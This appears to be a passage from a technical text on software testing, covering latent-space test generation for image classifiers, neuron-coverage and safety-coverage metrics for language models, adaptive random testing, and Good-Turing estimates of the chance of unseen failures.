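Testers can instead describe the inputs without looking inside the system. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, note that measuring a network's internal coverage can take a lot of resources, especially since developers retrain their models often. A list of input features stays the same when the model changes.

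An instance space map can serve as a list of the kinds of input to cover, with each area of the map as an entry. Neelofar, Smith-Miles and colleagues (2023) used one in *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* to show that common benchmarks for test-generation tools need more varied and difficult programs. Covering every value of a feature helps only if the feature is relevant to failure. For example, modularity and treewidth did not separate the easy families of hardware-verification problems from the hard ones.

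For images, a generator can supply the features. It turns a list of numbers into a picture, and the set of all such lists is its *latent space*. If ten numbers control the picture and the tester divides each number's possible values into three ranges, there are 59,049 combinations of ranges but only 405 pairs of ranges from two different numbers. The tester can cover these pairs much as with the 20 features of a driving scene.

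Exploring a latent space widely can produce unrecognisable pictures. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) studies this with a setting that pulls the numbers that encode each picture towards the average. A stronger pull makes the pictures more realistic but less varied. People checked up to 25 generated images per setting. The table gives results for handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

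| Images | Pull towards the average | Variety | Accepted by people | Accepted failures per 100 starting points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | 0.194 | 44% | 2.2 |
| Digits | Moderate | 0.152 | 80% | 4.4 |
| Digits | Adjusted for each image | 0.252 | 60% | 9.3 |
| Photographs | None | 0.424 | 52% | 4.7 |
| Photographs | Strongest tested | 0.338 | 64% | 13.5 |
| Photographs | Adjusted for each image | 0.421 | 52% | 5.1 |

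The least varied images produced failures most efficiently on the photographs, while the most varied did so on the digits. Each setting had only 11 to 25 accepted images, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they don't support the idea that more variety always means more failures. The results also show that testers have to check whether images are valid, because an unrecognisable picture can raise coverage without being a fair test.

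*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, a program that uses latent features to find out why a model fails. Detect changes one feature of a generated picture at a time and records how the classifier's confidence changes. A second model then names the feature and judges whether it should matter. A classifier that identifies glasses should respond when the glasses disappear, but in some pictures it also changed its answer when Detect altered only the eyebrows, the facial expression or the lighting.

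Detect found dependencies of this kind in models with high accuracy. Convolutional networks, which analyze an image starting from small patches, tended to rely on local details that often appear together. Transformers trained with less supervision tended to rely on broad conditions such as the surroundings. Such a finding is more useful than a single wrong answer because it describes a possible failure region that the tester can sample.

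However, the generator learns from the same kind of images as the classifier. If those images include hardly any children wearing glasses, the generator will rarely produce one, and the tester can cover the generator's whole latent space without noticing the gap. Detect also changes only the features that seem to affect the classifier most in the starting image, so it may miss a feature that matters only in combination with another.

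### Coverage metrics for language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?* (October 2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested whether neuron coverage works any better for language models. They used older, fairly small models, including BERT, T5 and a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama. In the main experiment, they made two altered versions of a set of 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly. In one, small changes such as "Htow" for "How" left the model's answer the same. In the other, similar changes such as "medicwne" for "medicine" made the answer wrong.

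Adding either set usually raised coverage, but the failing texts raised it by only about 0.3 percentage points more on average than the harmless ones. Coverage therefore hardly reflects failures, and because the two sets were the same size, this comparison is close to a direct test of that. Using coverage to guide the creation of new tests increased the number of failing inputs by only a few per cent.

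The metrics were better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues replaced most of the original set with slightly altered copies of a small part of it, which should lower coverage. On classification tasks, coverage was higher for the varied set than for the repetitive one in 26 of 33 cases. A tester could therefore use low neuron coverage as a sign that a test set is repetitive, though simpler comparisons of the texts might show this too.

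Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, designed a metric specifically for safety tests. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on 100 harmful prompts and record its internal values in the middle layers.
2. Use a standard statistical method to find the 64 directions in which these values vary most. Each direction stands for a concept related to safety, though it need not match a concept that people would name.
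3. Run the test prompts and measure what share of the 64 directions at least one prompt activates strongly. Related metrics count pairs of directions, levels of activation, or clusters of similar prompts.

Wei and colleagues checked the metrics on test sets they had altered in known ways. Adding harmless prompts should not improve a safety test, but it raised the average neuron-level score by 21.6% on one benchmark and 43.3% on another. It raised the average RACC score by only 0.8% on the first benchmark. Rewording existing prompts also made little difference to RACC. Adding successful attacks raised it more than adding ordinary harmful prompts did.

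The fairest comparison kept the number of prompts fixed and replaced some of them with successful attacks. On the first benchmark, this raised five of the six RACC metrics by about 4% on average across three models and left the sixth almost unchanged. So the metrics respond in the intended direction, but not strongly. Because the researchers already knew that these attacks worked, the result doesn't show that a tester who raises the score will find unknown weaknesses.

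The list of 64 directions again depends on its source, 100 prompts that the researchers drew from the same benchmarks they used for testing. If those prompts omit a kind of harm, the list may have no direction for it, and a test set could score well without covering it. Drawing the prompts evenly from every category of harm reduces this risk only for categories that somebody has already named.

### Placing tests far apart

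Some testers try to spread their tests out instead of writing a list. Failing inputs often form blocks or strips, so if a program handles one input correctly, it will probably handle neighboring inputs too. *Adaptive random testing* uses this idea. In the best-known version, the tester draws ten random candidates, measures the distance from each to the nearest earlier test, and runs the candidate with the greatest distance.

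Even ideal spacing can't help very much. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the program fails on an interval of length 0.001 at an unknown place. Random testing needs 1,000 tests on average to hit it. If a tester instead spaces 1,000 tests 0.001 apart, one of them must land in the interval, and the tester will reach it after about 500 tests on average. In 2008 Chen and Merkel proved that, without information about where the failures are, no method can do much better than halving the number of tests. Halving helps if random testing needs 1,000 tests, but makes no practical difference if it needs 10^170.

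Arcuri and Briand criticized the method in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness?* (2011), after experiments on 3,727 programs with deliberately inserted faults. They objected mainly to the time needed to calculate distances. With ten candidates, choosing test number n takes 10 × (n − 1) distance calculations, so n tests take about 5n², or 12.5 billion for 50,000 tests. On a small program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took far too long to be practical. When both methods ran the same small number of tests, the adaptive method was only slightly more likely to find a failure.

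How much this matters depends on how long each test takes. Suppose a distance calculation takes 10 nanoseconds and a test takes a microsecond. Random testing can then run 100,000 tests in a tenth of a second, while the adaptive method needs about two minutes of distance calculations to run 50,000. But if each test is a one-minute driving simulation, or an answer that a person has to grade, two minutes of calculation is short compared with the time saved by running many fewer tests. Later versions, such as VPP-ART, also reduce the number of distance calculations.

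The method works less well when inputs have many dimensions. If each input consists of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1, the distance between two inputs averages about 4.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. Random tests are already about equally far apart, so choosing among ten candidates gains little.

The choice of distance has the same effect as the choice of list. For lists of 1,000 different numbers, one measure is the number of pairs in the wrong order, which runs from 0 for a sorted list to 499,500 for a reversed one. Spreading tests out along this scale helps only if the tester can produce lists in the parts of the scale that existing tests don't cover. If the tester constructs lists at evenly spaced values, the first is the sorted list that makes the toy quicksort slow. Drawing random candidates and keeping the most distant would not find it, because nearly all shuffles have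 between 239,000 and 260,000 pairs in the wrong order.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

The failures that testers have already seen give some evidence of how much is missing from a coverage list, which the list itself can't show. Ecologists face the same problem when they catch butterflies to find out which species live in a meadow. If they have caught most species many times, few are probably left to find, but if they have caught many species only once, the next catch may well be a new one. Marcel Böhme's *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018) applies this reasoning to software, treating each test as a catch and each kind of behaviour or failure as a species.

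The statistician I. J. Good published the basic estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, with whom Good had worked on wartime codebreaking. After n random tests, the chance that the next one shows a new kind of failure is about

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / n.

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 tests and sees several kinds of failure, five of them exactly once. The chance that the next test shows a new kind is then about 5 in 10,000.

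To see why this works, let pᵢ be the probability that a random test shows failure kind i. The probability of seeing that kind exactly once in n tests is

n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1),

because any of the n tests could be the one that shows it, and the other n − 1 must not. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number seen exactly once. Dividing by n leaves the sum of

pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1).

Each term is the probability that the first n − 1 tests miss kind i and test n shows it. The sum is therefore the chance that test n shows a new kind. When n is large, the chance for test n + 1 is almost the same. The tester doesn't need to know any of the probabilities or the number of kinds.

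If a system with this estimate receives a million inputs a day from the same distribution, about 500 of them will cause kinds of failure that the testers never saw. The estimate doesn't show how many unseen kinds there are. There could be five, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 500, each with a probability of 1 in a million. The statistician Anne Chao's formula for a rough minimum is the square of the number of kinds seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. With five kinds seen once and two seen twice, the minimum is 25/4, or about six unseen kinds.

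Five is a small count, so the true chance could plausibly be half or twice the estimate. If no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, but unseen kinds may still exist. After 10,000 tests without any failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a separate kind. The faulty competition programs that the coding agent exposed count as 578 kinds of failure if grouped by nearly identical code, but 224 if grouped by problem and type of mistake. Finer groups usually leave more kinds with a single example, which raises the estimate. Failures that the oracle doesn't detect are not counted.

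The derivation uses the same probabilities pᵢ for the tests already run and for the next one, so the estimate holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. An estimate from shuffled lists, like the rule-of-three limit, doesn't apply to a user who sends sorted ones. A kind of failure that is very rare under the test distribution adds almost nothing to the estimate, even if it is common in deployment.

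For the same reason, the simple formula does not apply to a search that learns from earlier results. Such a search draws each new input from a different distribution, so the failures already found are not a random sample from the distribution of the next test. The formula also does not apply to a benchmark whose makers picked the items by hand.

Testers can combine the estimate with a coverage list to decide what to test next. For the sorting program, they could draw 1,000 random lists from each of the five entries and calculate a separate estimate for each entry. If four entries show no failures and the fifth shows eight kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next list from the fifth entry triggers a new kind is about 8 in 1,000. The next tests should probably come from that entry.
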